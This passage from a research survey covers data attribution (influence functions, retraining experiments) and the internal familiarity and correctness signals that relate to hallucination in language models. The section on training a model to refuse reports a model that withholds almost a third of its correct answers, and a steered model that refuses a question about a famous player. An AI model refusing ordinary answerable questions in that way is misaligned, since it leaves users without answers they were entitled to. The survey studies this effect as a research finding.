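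The most direct test is to retrain the model without the document. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs of a small GPT-2 model to test just 50 examples this way, with a training set of only 1,024 short texts. Because results vary with the random starting conditions, it used 50 starting points, and for each one it trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each lacked one example.

*Influence functions*, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. For a training document z and an answer q, the estimate is

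change in the loss on q when z is removed ≈ (1/N) g_q · H⁻¹ g_z,

where N is the number of training documents. The *gradient* g_z lists how much the loss on the document would change if each weight increased slightly, and g_q does the same for the answer. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the current weights, and therefore how firmly the data as a whole hold them in place. The term H⁻¹g_z/N estimates how far the weights would move if the document stopped pulling on them. Combining this with g_q gives the effect on the answer. A positive result means that removing the document would make the answer less likely.

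For example, suppose a model with a single weight w has to fit ten numbers with a mean of 5, and its loss on each number x is ½(w − x)². Training sets w to the mean. One of the numbers is 14, so its gradient is 5 − 14 = −9. The curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this number will shift w by −9/10 = −0.9. The true shift is −1.0, because the other nine numbers have a mean of 4.

The formula is much less reliable for language models because it assumes that training stopped at a minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds that the usual mathematical fixes move the estimate away from the effect of deleting an example. The matrix H is also far too large to invert, since it has a row and a column for every weight. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats the network's layers as independent, but even then, ranking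 all the training documents for one answer would take about as much computing as training the model did.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related family of methods, which follow the training run step by step, against actual retraining. The standard version assumes a simpler training algorithm than developers use. On GPT-2, its ranking of examples correlated at 0.37 to 0.48 with the true ranking, and correcting the assumption raised this to between 0.73 and 0.84. On the larger Llama 3.2 1B, the corrected method reached 0.67 when training changed the weights in very small steps, but only 0.28 with larger steps. A method that works on one training run may therefore fail on another.

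### Facts and procedures

The best-known study to apply influence functions to this question is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). It used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The factual answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the smaller model's questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7 per cent and zero.

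The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often showed how to do the calculation. For 16 of 20 questions about the slope of a line in the smaller model, and all 20 in the larger one, the 100 most influential documents included some that gave the method in code or as a formula. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, whereas the models mostly drew on different documents for different factual questions.

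The results only partly support the idea that facts come from a few documents and reasoning from many. Individual documents usually had more influence on factual answers than on reasoning answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But the most influential documents did not account for a larger share of the total influence on factual answers, and in the larger model their share was slightly smaller. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it.

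They also examined only a sample of the training data, so documents outside it that contained the exact worked answers might have had a large influence. However, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in sampled documents that were not among the 500 most influential.

### A new answer with three sources

Suppose a small training corpus has only three documents on how to calculate a slope. One is a computer program containing the line m = (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1), one is an exam question about the formula, and one works through an example with small numbers. We ask a model trained on this corpus for the slope of the line through (1013, 47) and (1029, 159). It writes (159 − 47)/(1029 − 1013) = 112/16 = 7.

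A string search finds no document containing this calculation. Influence analysis estimates how much the logarithm of the answer's probability would fall if a given document were missing from the training data. It gives the three documents scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and no other document scores above 0.01. The three scores add up to 1.2, so without these documents the answer should be only e^(−1.2), or about 30 per cent, as likely. The sentence is therefore new, but the model derived it from three sources. This is interpolation if we measure position by the pattern of the calculation.

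To confirm the result, we would retrain the model twice, once without the three documents and once without three random documents of the same length. The answer's probability should fall much further when the three original documents are removed. In a web-sized corpus, thousands of pages explain slopes, so removing any three would make little difference.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran a check of this kind for grammar. They trained small models on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical patterns, such as the choice between "themselves" and "herself" in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that a hand-written rule identified as examples of it. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences and trained again. In all 15 cases, accuracy fell further than when they removed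 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences that shared vocabulary with the test items reduced accuracy less than removing the influential ones. Influence analysis therefore found real sources that a search for the pattern or its words would have missed, although grammar may be easier to trace than facts.

### Can these methods find the source of a fact?

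Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training pairs of GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test items that only the first model got right, because the deleted sentences had probably made the difference there. They then ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the right answer than a wrong one, and looked at the top ten. For the pattern in "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of these sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35 per cent mentioned both things that the fact connects.

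In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the fact's two names, such as Paris without France. Some of these sentences may still have helped, because a model learns which names are common as well as which belong together. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the well-supported facts, and it lost only 261 of them when the researchers removed the supporting sentences they could identify. The researchers may have missed some of the evidence for the rest, or the model may have used general associations to pick the right option, since the test was multiple-choice.

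Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, found something similar in OLMo 2. They replaced documents in one stretch of the original training data and repeated that part of the training. Without the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the model learned fewer of the facts it had originally learned there. Its accuracy on them was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than it would have been by always choosing the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either half, which was 17 to 44 per cent of the documents in that stretch. Repeating the same stretch unchanged also gave a slightly different model each time, so one retrained model is not enough to show that a document mattered.

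Repetition causes problems for influence scores, as it does for counterfactual memorisation. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding up individual influence scores underestimates the effect of removing a group of similar examples. Adding a correction for each pair of examples brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining in all six of the paper's small-scale tests.

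A high influence score may also reflect the form of a text more than its content. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five test sets in seven answer formats and compared their gradients. The similarity was about 0.4, after a correction for noise, between different tasks with the same type of answer, but about zero when the same questions had different types of answer. These gradients came only from short answers, so the effect could be weaker for whole documents.

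### Writing the training data

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about where a model learned a fact by inventing the fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained an open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on made-up information, such as a function that always returns the same made-up value. The model could have learned each function's value only from the documents about that function.

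With one document per fact, the method from *TRAK* (2023) ranked the correct document first about 90 per cent of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10 per cent of its top 50 were correct. EK-FAC's score fell from 70 to 45 per cent. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the true sources. A plain keyword search did well throughout, because each function had a unique name.

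Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the methods score a document. The methods average over all the tokens in a document, although only a few of them state the fact. The gradient for a token is also proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that token, so the gradients for the words that state a fact shrink as the model learns it. When the model predicts the key word with a probability of 0.99, this factor is only 0.01.

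They fixed this by replacing the usual loss, −log p, with −log[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient lacks the factor 1 − p, and by counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one experiment with 50 documents per fact, plus the misleading extra documents, these changes raised the success rate of a simple gradient comparison from 1 to 100 per cent.

Changing the loss also helped in a test that retrained models on a separate set of real facts. The test used only facts that a model could give after training on a collection of short abstracts but not before. Removing the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered accuracy by 8 per cent when TRAK used the old loss and by 40 per cent when it used the new one. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the drop from 30 to 46 per cent.

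*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) reports an experiment in which the researchers controlled all of the training data. They trained models with up to 1.6 billion weights from scratch on a database of facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "track" and a song title. They left some subjects out entirely. When a model gave a wrong answer, they could tell whether the fact was missing from its training data or the model had been trained on it but failed to store it.

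Even the largest model, after the longest training on a small part of the database, gave wrong answers for about 5 per cent of the facts it had seen. Making it choose more probable tokens cut this to 1.5 per cent, but it then gave fewer of the correct answers to questions that had several. On unseen facts, every model was wrong at least half the time. The models could not have recalled these facts, so they must have inferred or guessed their correct answers from other entries. They needed at least 20 passes through the data to get close to the lowest error rate on seen facts, and continued training eventually made them worse on unseen ones.

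The study also trained detectors to spot wrong answers, and by one common measure they did worse on larger models. But larger models made fewer errors, and this measure falls as errors become rarer, even if a detector ranks answers just as well.

### What outsiders can do with closed models

Outsiders cannot apply any of these methods to a model whose developer keeps both the weights and the training data secret. A string search requires the data, influence functions require the data and the weights, and repeating part of the training also requires copies of the model saved during training. Ruis and colleagues could study Cohere's models because they had access to the models and their training data.

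If only the weights are public, researchers can test whether a model has memorised a particular text, as Cooper and colleagues did with novels, but they cannot list everything the model might have drawn on. For a fully closed model, they can search the web for a possible source. Finding one does not show that the developer trained on it, and a failed search does little to rule out a source in the training data, which may include private or machine-written text. This uncertainty makes disputes over credit for AI mathematics harder to settle. Some developers design models whose outputs are easier to trace. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that links its outputs to training data, and other researchers train models to cite the documents they were trained on.

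### An experiment on self-knowledge of origin

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests models' reports of which information in the prompt they relied on. It removes one piece of information at a time, generates several new answers and compares the effect with the model's report. Information that only supports an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence.

In a similar test for training data, researchers could train two identical copies of a model, A and B, on different corpora. They would write both corpora so that the answer to the same question has a different origin in each model.

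| Output | A's corpus | B's corpus | Origin in A | Origin in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented person's birthday | States it in 20 documents | Omits it | Recalled | Interpolated: a typical date |
| A false claim about an invented town | Repeats it | Omits it | Recalled, and false | Interpolated, if B produces it at all |
| A new sum of two six-digit numbers | Sums of up to four digits | Sums of up to eight digits | Extrapolated | Interpolated |

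Half the people and towns would appear only in A's corpus and half only in B's, and the two corpora would match in style, length and how often each kind of name occurs. The researchers would confirm the labels by comparing the probabilities the two models give the same answer. If A gives a birthday a probability of 0.95 and B gives it 0.003, A's answer depends on the 20 documents, but if both give it 0.4, the answer doesn't depend on them. Some documents would state false facts, so that the researchers wouldn't mistake a signal that a statement is true for a signal of where the model learned it.

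The researchers would then train a probe to predict the labels from the models' hidden states and test it on new people, towns and sums. A classifier that sees only the question should do no better than chance on the birthdays, because each question has one label in A and another in B. If the probe does better, it must be using information about the model. It would also have to beat a rule based on the probability the model assigns to its answer, since a model may be confident without having a separate record of the answer's origin.

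Finally, the researchers would ask both models whether they had learned each answer or worked it out, and score the replies against the labels. For the reports to count as self-knowledge, A and B would have to give different replies about the same birthday, each matching that model's own training. The researchers could also change the internal signal that the probe found to test whether the reports depend on it. Starting from an open model, as Yu and colleagues did, would require less compute, making it practical to repeat the experiment with several random seeds.

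## Internal signals of familiarity, and what they fail to show

Most researchers who look inside a model for signs of where its answers come from don't control its training data, so they sort questions by whether the model answers them correctly, then look for differences between the hidden states. The clearest difference they have found is a *familiarity signal*, an internal state that tracks whether the model has learned much about the person or thing in the question. This signal helps to catch answers that a model makes up about people it has barely encountered, but it helps much less with false statements about famous people, where the model may recall something real and apply it to the wrong question.

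### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a direction, b is a constant, and most of the amounts a are zero for any given hidden state. A direction is active when its amount is above zero. Directions often match something a person can name, such as a topic or tone.

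The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the names in between. They scored each direction by taking the share of known names that activated it and subtracting the share of unknown names that did. They then picked the direction with the most consistently high score across all four types of name, and reversed the subtraction to pick one for unknown names.

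The known-name direction is active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name direction is active on the made-up names Wilson Brown (a player), "20 Angry Men" (a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (a Beatles song). The best directions were in the middle layers. They also worked on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, with the unknown-name direction active more often on these titles and the known-name direction less often.

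The model also uses this information. When Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of the unknown-name direction to the hidden states of the 2-billion-weight chat model, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction had a smaller effect on refusals, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss.

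These additions were about twice as large as the hidden states themselves, so they show what the direction can do more than what it ordinarily does. For better evidence of its ordinary role, the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

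Part of the mechanism is *attention*, the operation that moves information between token positions. When a model answers a question about a player, certain attention components copy facts from the position of the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These components attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made them attend less even to famous names, so the signal helps control whether the model retrieves facts.

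Ferrando and colleagues found both directions in the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. The same directions controlled refusals in the chat model, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. This fits the earlier finding that base models can contain information about what they have learned without it showing in their outputs.

### A default refusal that misfires

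Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit, meaning a group of connected internal features, is on by default and makes Claude say it doesn't have enough information to answer. When a question mentions someone well known, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities become active and suppress this circuit, so Claude answers. Claude declines to answer about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, because nothing suppresses the circuit. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, Claude asserted that Batkin plays chess.

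This arrangement explains a common kind of hallucination. Suppose that a scientist's name appears in the author lists of hundreds of papers, but no document in the training data gives the scientist's birthplace. If a user asks where the scientist was born, the familiar name activates the known-entity features, which suppress the refusal. The model then gives a typical birthplace for someone with that kind of name and career, as fluently as it would answer a question about Michael Jordan. Anthropic reports that such misfires can occur without any intervention when a name is familiar to Claude but it has no other information about the person.

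The familiarity signal is correct about the name here, because the model has seen it often. But familiarity with the name doesn't show that the model knows the fact in question. Ferrando and colleagues' method provides little evidence about such cases, because they dropped some of the half-known names when they sorted their data.

They also looked for a direction that distinguishes right from wrong answers when a chat model answers instead of declining. The best one in an earlier Gemma model reached an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary sentences about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. So the model has some internal signal of uncertainty about the answer itself, but this signal would miss many errors.

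### Errors that look like recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines which errors the internal signals reveal. It divides answers into three groups: correct answers, wrong answers that depend strongly on the name in the question (*associated hallucinations*), and wrong answers that don't (*unassociated hallucinations*).

They illustrate the difference with Barack Obama and Chicago. The two names often occur together in text, so a model links them. The link gives a correct answer if the question is where Obama taught law, but a false one if the question is where he was born, which is Honolulu. In both cases, the model draws on something it learned about Obama. By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" simply because Portland is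 a plausible city. The paper's example of a correct completion, that Obama "studied in the city of Chicago", is itself an error of the first kind, since he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The experiments covered only four kinds of fact about people: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly. Cheang and colleagues then blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. This gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

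Unassociated errors were recognisable from their hidden states, which were fairly similar to one another. In layer 25 of Llama, their average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors. When a model has learned little about a name, its hidden state contains mostly the question's wording, which is the same for everyone. A name it has learned a lot about fills the hidden state with details of that person, whether or not those details answer the question.

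Cheang and colleagues then tested five detectors on balanced sets of right and wrong answers. Three were probes, trained respectively on the hidden state of the name, the attention to the name and the hidden state of the last token. The fourth used only the probability of the answer, and the fifth used only the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Detector | Llama 3 8B, associated errors | Llama 3 8B, unassociated errors | Mistral 7B, associated errors | Mistral 7B, unassociated errors |
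|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Llama therefore assigned associated errors as much probability as correct answers, so a confidence threshold would separate them no better than chance. Checking whether repeated answers to the same question agreed did only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.62. Even a probe trained specifically on associated errors, set at a middle threshold, caught only 60 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 32 per cent of correct answers. For unassociated errors, the corresponding figures were 87 and about 8 per cent.

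Associated errors are also most common for the subjects people ask about most. They made up 1 per cent of Llama's answers about the least-viewed people and 14 per cent of those about the most-viewed. Of the answers about the most-viewed people, 52 per cent were correct and 34 per cent were unassociated errors, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. A product that mainly answers questions about well-known people would make many errors that look like recall.

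### Training a model to refuse

If a model's hidden states distinguish two kinds of answer, further training should be able to teach the model to respond differently to each. Cheang and colleagues tested this by training Llama to refuse 1,000 questions it had answered with unassociated errors, while leaving 1,000 correct answers unchanged. The model then refused 82 per cent of new questions that had led to unassociated errors before training. When they trained a separate copy to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33 per cent of new questions of that kind.

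The first copy also refused 28 per cent of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5 per cent of the questions that it had originally answered correctly. For these two groups, the training made the model more reluctant to answer in general, but no more so where it had been wrong than where it had been right. Someone who measured only the fall in hallucinations would see a large improvement and miss that the model had also withheld almost a third of its correct answers.

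Cheang and colleagues made their labels by blocking attention, so the labels need careful interpretation. They classed errors as associated if they depended on the name as strongly as correct answers do, so we would expect associated errors and correct answers to have similar attention patterns. The researchers acknowledge this and report a further check, in which damaging the name's hidden states also changed both kinds of answer. But those hidden states can influence the answer only through attention from later tokens, the same route the researchers blocked to make the labels, so this check is less independent than it seems.

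This objection weakens the detection results less. A probe could use any other information in the hidden states that distinguished a correct father from an incorrect one, but there was little for it to use. Strong dependence on a name still doesn't prove that the model learned a misleading association from its training text, because nobody searched that text. A model that guesses a father's surname from the child's would also depend heavily on the name. However, these errors are concentrated among famous people, which suggests that such guesses aren't the main cause.

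### Does anything track correctness itself?

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, November 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained probes on one collection of trivia questions and tested them on two others. Earlier probes often failed such tests because they had learned quirks of the collection they were trained on, for example that long answers were more often wrong.

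To prevent this, Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct. "Paris" followed by "True" counts as correct, and so does a wrong answer followed by "False". Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not predict the label from the answer alone or the added word alone. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, with 2 or 3 billion weights.

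The probes reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.76 on new questions from the original collection, TriviaQA. Without further training, they reached 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things. They beat conventional probes in five of the six transfer tests. Because the signal carries over to new collections, it can't consist entirely of quirks in TriviaQA.

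The balancing doesn't rule out every shortcut, as Bhandari and colleagues partly concede. Their main probe was a small neural network, which can combine two clues. If short answers are more often right, it can learn to treat "short answer, True" and "long answer, False" as matches without using the model's knowledge. A linear probe can't combine separate clues this way. The strongest linear probes on the original collection still reached 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA, so this shortcut probably doesn't explain the whole result.

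The added word may also help create the signal. When the researchers applied their probes to answers without it, Gemma's AUROC was 0.70, but the main probe detected no reliable signal in Llama or Qwen. In those two models, the information may become usable only once the model reads a proposed verdict. The signal would then be more like the result of checking an answer than something present while the model produces one.

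The two studies are compatible. Bhandari and colleagues did not divide errors into associated and unassociated ones, and an overall score can be high even if a detector fails on the rarer kind. In Cheang and colleagues' Llama data, 84 per cent of errors were unassociated. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 on these and 0.69 on the associated ones would score 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.89 overall. If it had no sensitivity to truth, and so did no better than guessing on the associated errors, it would still score 0.86, just 0.03 lower.

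Together, the results support the claim that models contain information that predicts correctness across different collections of questions, but they don't show that this information goes far beyond familiarity. The AUROC of 0.69 for associated errors in Llama is clearly above chance, so the model may contain some information besides familiarity, though the score could partly reflect the type of question if some of the four facts are harder than others. Testing the November probes separately on associated errors would help determine whether they detect more than familiarity.

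### Other people's errors

Many of the much higher scores in the literature come from an easier test. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave models ready-made right and wrong answers to read. A simple linear probe averaged an AUROC of 0.95 across three models and three datasets, and detection approached 0.98 in Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the signal lay along one direction, the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers. When that direction was removed, the AUROC fell to 0.50.

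The same direction failed to separate right answers from wrong ones when the model wrote them itself. In a small pilot with 817 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its AUROC was 0.48, although a probe had reached 0.94 on the ready-made answers. The directions also differed greatly between datasets. A model has often learned things that conflict with a false sentence written by someone else, but when it writes a falsehood itself, the associations it learned may have led to the error.

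High scores on text that a model didn't write are therefore poor evidence that the model has a signal of its own errors. They are even weaker evidence about where those errors come from, because the model's training can't be the reason for text it didn't produce.

### Facts, rules of thumb and guesses

Correct answers need sorting too. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored this fact about the author, or it may have relied on the name sounding Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, distinguish four situations:

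1. In exact recall, the model has memorised the fact and retrieves it.
2. With a rule of thumb, it relies on a surface clue, such as the form of a name.
3. In guesswork, it names something of the right type but changes its answer when the question changes wording.
4. In generic text, it continues a sentence without supplying a fact.

The researchers built examples of each for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. For rules of thumb, they used invented people, about whom a model can't have memorised facts. For exact recall, they took correct answers that stayed the same when they reworded the question, concerned fairly popular subjects and showed no obvious surface clue. The distinction matters for older research because, in a standard set of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, they judged that 510 probably relied on rules of thumb and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to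 have memorised.

They compared the four situations using *causal tracing*, which damages the model's representation of the subject, restores one internal state at a time, and measures how much of the answer's original probability returns. For exact recall in GPT-2 XL, restoring middle-layer states at the end of the subject's name was decisive, while late layers at the end of the prompt mattered more for guesses and generic text. A small classifier given these patterns identified the situation correctly 72 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

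This result comes closest of those here to identifying an answer's origin, because the exact-recall examples correspond to recall and the rule-of-thumb examples to interpolation from similar names. But the examples differ in other ways. The rule-of-thumb subjects are all invented, so the classifier may again be partly detecting unfamiliar names, and the generic sentences come from Wikipedia while the others follow templates. All the exact-recall examples are also true, so the experiment can't show what patterns a memorised falsehood would produce. Causal tracing also requires many artificial runs of the model. Someone studying the model can collect the patterns this way, but the model does not have them available when it answers.

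### Not knowing, or having several good options

A model can also be uncertain about the next word without lacking any knowledge. If it gives "lakes" a probability of 5 per cent after "Sweden has beautiful", the rest may be spread over "landscapes", "cities" and other good continuations. An equally wide spread after "Vänern is the largest lake in" would mean that the model doesn't know which country the lake is in. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues tried to separate the two cases in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024).

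They used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. For each position in a text, they measured the *entropy* of a model's predictions, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 2 bits when four words are equally likely and 3 bits when eight are. They selected positions where the original LLaMA 7B had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. If the 65-billion-parameter version was almost certain at the same position, they labelled the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. If the large model was just as unsure, they assumed that several words could fit there.

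A linear probe on the small model distinguished these cases in Wikipedia articles with an AUROC of 0.93, while the small model's own entropy reached only 0.54. Without further training, the probe reached 0.79 on computer code and 0.88 on a question-and-answer forum. These results are for an easier version of the task that left out intermediate cases. Accuracy was about 75 per cent when those cases were included. Ahdritz and colleagues write in a plain-language account of the work that their classifiers still miss too many cases in realistic text.

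They also tried a method that needs no large model. They gave the small model a completed sentence, "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", followed by the same sentence without its last word. A model that treats the question as having one answer should repeat the word it was shown, even if that word is wrong. After "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", it should be less likely to repeat "landscapes", because other words remain acceptable. The method separated the two cases on LLaMA 7B with an AUROC of about 0.70. It failed on the Pythia models, which tended to repeat the word in either case.

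This research shows that low probability has at least two causes and that hidden states help to tell them apart. But it starts from positions where the model is uncertain, and models are usually confident when they make errors based on learned associations. A model that has linked Obama firmly to Chicago may never show enough uncertainty for the test to apply. The large model can also be confident and wrong, in which case the label reflects its agreement with a common mistake.

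### Right answers the model doesn't give

A model that answers wrongly may still have the right answer in its weights. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined questions on which a model's output ranked some other word above the first token of the correct answer. They trained a probe on the intermediate layers to pick out the correct token from a set that also included up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. Across eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the probe ranked the correct token first in 27 to 31 per cent of these failures, compared with 10 to 15 per cent for a control probe trained on random labels.

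Ruscio and Thompson caution against calling this belief. They also decoded the hidden states with two other methods, and all three agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent of failures. Whether an answer counts as readable therefore depends a good deal on the decoding method.

To find out why the model did not choose the correct token, the researchers looked at the last step, where the final hidden state gives each token a score. In 67 to 82 per cent of failures, the average final state already favoured the wrong token over the correct one, and such built-in preferences were related to how common a word is. When they raised the correct token's support to the level typical of successful answers, it ranked first in 83 to 92 per cent of failures. The whole answer was then right in only 30 to 38 per cent, because a correct first token can still lead to the wrong name. The edit also requires knowing the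 right answer in advance, so it can't be used to correct errors.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. The researchers found pairs of prompts that asked the same question in different formats, where one succeeded and the other failed. Copying a late hidden state from the successful run into the failed one restored the first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with at most 12 per cent when the state came from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 pairs per model, but the results show that a model may store a fact and still not retrieve it reliably.

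This complicates the idea of a half-known name. When a familiarity signal suppresses a refusal, the model may have stored the relevant fact and may still produce a more common alternative. An observer would then see a confident but false answer about a familiar name, although the weights contained every fact needed for the correct one.

### How a perfect probe can mislead

The probes in any of this work could be detecting which test set a question came from, rather than the property they were trained to detect. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* took 250 questions from each of three test sets and labelled one set as deduction, one as induction and one as abduction (choosing the best explanation). Probes seemed to recognise the three kinds of reasoning perfectly, but each kind corresponded to exactly one test set, so a probe trained to name the test set was necessarily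 perfect too.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* then removed everything in the hidden states that a linear model could predict from the identity of the test set, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to about 33.5 per cent, which is chance. But removing the identity of the test set also removes the label, so accuracy would have collapsed even if the model did use three kinds of reasoning. The paper acknowledges that the procedure may discard a genuine signal. The experiment therefore shows only that the perfect score was no evidence for such a signal, not that the signal was absent.

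In a steering test, pushing the hidden states from one kind of reasoning towards another corrected 40 per cent of a small set of wrong answers, while pushing them in random directions corrected 32 per cent on average. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

A probe for origin could fail in the same way. If all the recalled examples were capital cities, all the interpolated ones birthdays and all the extrapolated ones long sums, the probe could score 100 per cent by recognising the topic rather than the origin. The experiment described earlier, with two differently trained copies of a model, would avoid this.

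### Which origins the signals separate

The best-supported contrast is between recalling something about a familiar name and filling in a typical value for an unfamiliar one, which covers only one form of recall and one form of interpolation. An internal signal of this difference is readable in several models, and the interventions on Gemma and Claude show that it also affects whether those two models answer. The signal could probably be used to detect an invented birthday for someone the model doesn't recognize.

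A familiarity signal would not reliably catch a popular misconception, because the subject appears often in the training data and the model stores the falsehood as it stores facts. None of these studies separates interpolation from extrapolation. A sum longer than any in the training data contains no name to recognise, and all its digits are familiar, so there is no reason to expect a familiarity signal to show when the model leaves its training range.

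The models are also small and mostly old. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024), nearly all the evidence about models' own answers comes from open models with at most 14 billion weights. Many of these date from 2023 or 2024, and GPT-2 XL dates from 2019. The few comparisons by size show no consistent trend. Steering had less effect on refusals in the larger Gemma than in the smaller one, while detection of ready-made errors improved steadily up to 70 billion weights. Neither result shows how strong a familiarity signal is in the much larger models in use now, or how much their answers depend on it.

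## What models say about where their answers came from

The simplest way to find out where a model's answer came from is to ask the model. This requires no probe or access to the training data or weights, so it can be done even with a closed model. The reply, called an *origin report*, is useful only if it depends on something that differs between, for example, a recalled birthday and an invented one. The fluency of the report is not evidence that it does. Psychologists have the same problem with people, who are often sincere but wrong about where they learned something.

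### How people judge where a memory came from

Someone who believes that a café has closed may have read it, heard it from a friend or assumed it after seeing dark windows. *Source monitoring* is the process of working out which. People infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because it carries no label. According to *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026), memories of things people perceived tend to have more sensory detail, and memories of things they imagined tend to have more traces of the thinking behind them. People can therefore mistake a vividly imagined event for a real one. In experiments where people see some words and make up others, they often remember a made-up word as one they saw.

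People can also sense that they would recognise an answer they can't recall. The psychologist Joseph Hart studied this *feeling of knowing* in 1965. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experience, the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person can't produce a word but can tell that other suggestions are wrong, and often has some idea of the word's initial letter and approximate length.

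A person's feeling of knowing is also partly an inference. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter argued in 1992 that it can come from familiarity with the terms of the question, whether or not the person has the answer. This looks much like what happens when Claude's refusal circuit misfires and a familiar name is enough to make the model answer.

A model's report of where an answer came from could therefore be an inference, and often wrong, and still be about as good as a person's. The important question is whether the model bases that inference on its own internal state or only on clues that anyone could see.

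### What would count as a model reading its own state

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for what the paper calls introspective awareness. For origin reports, they come to this:

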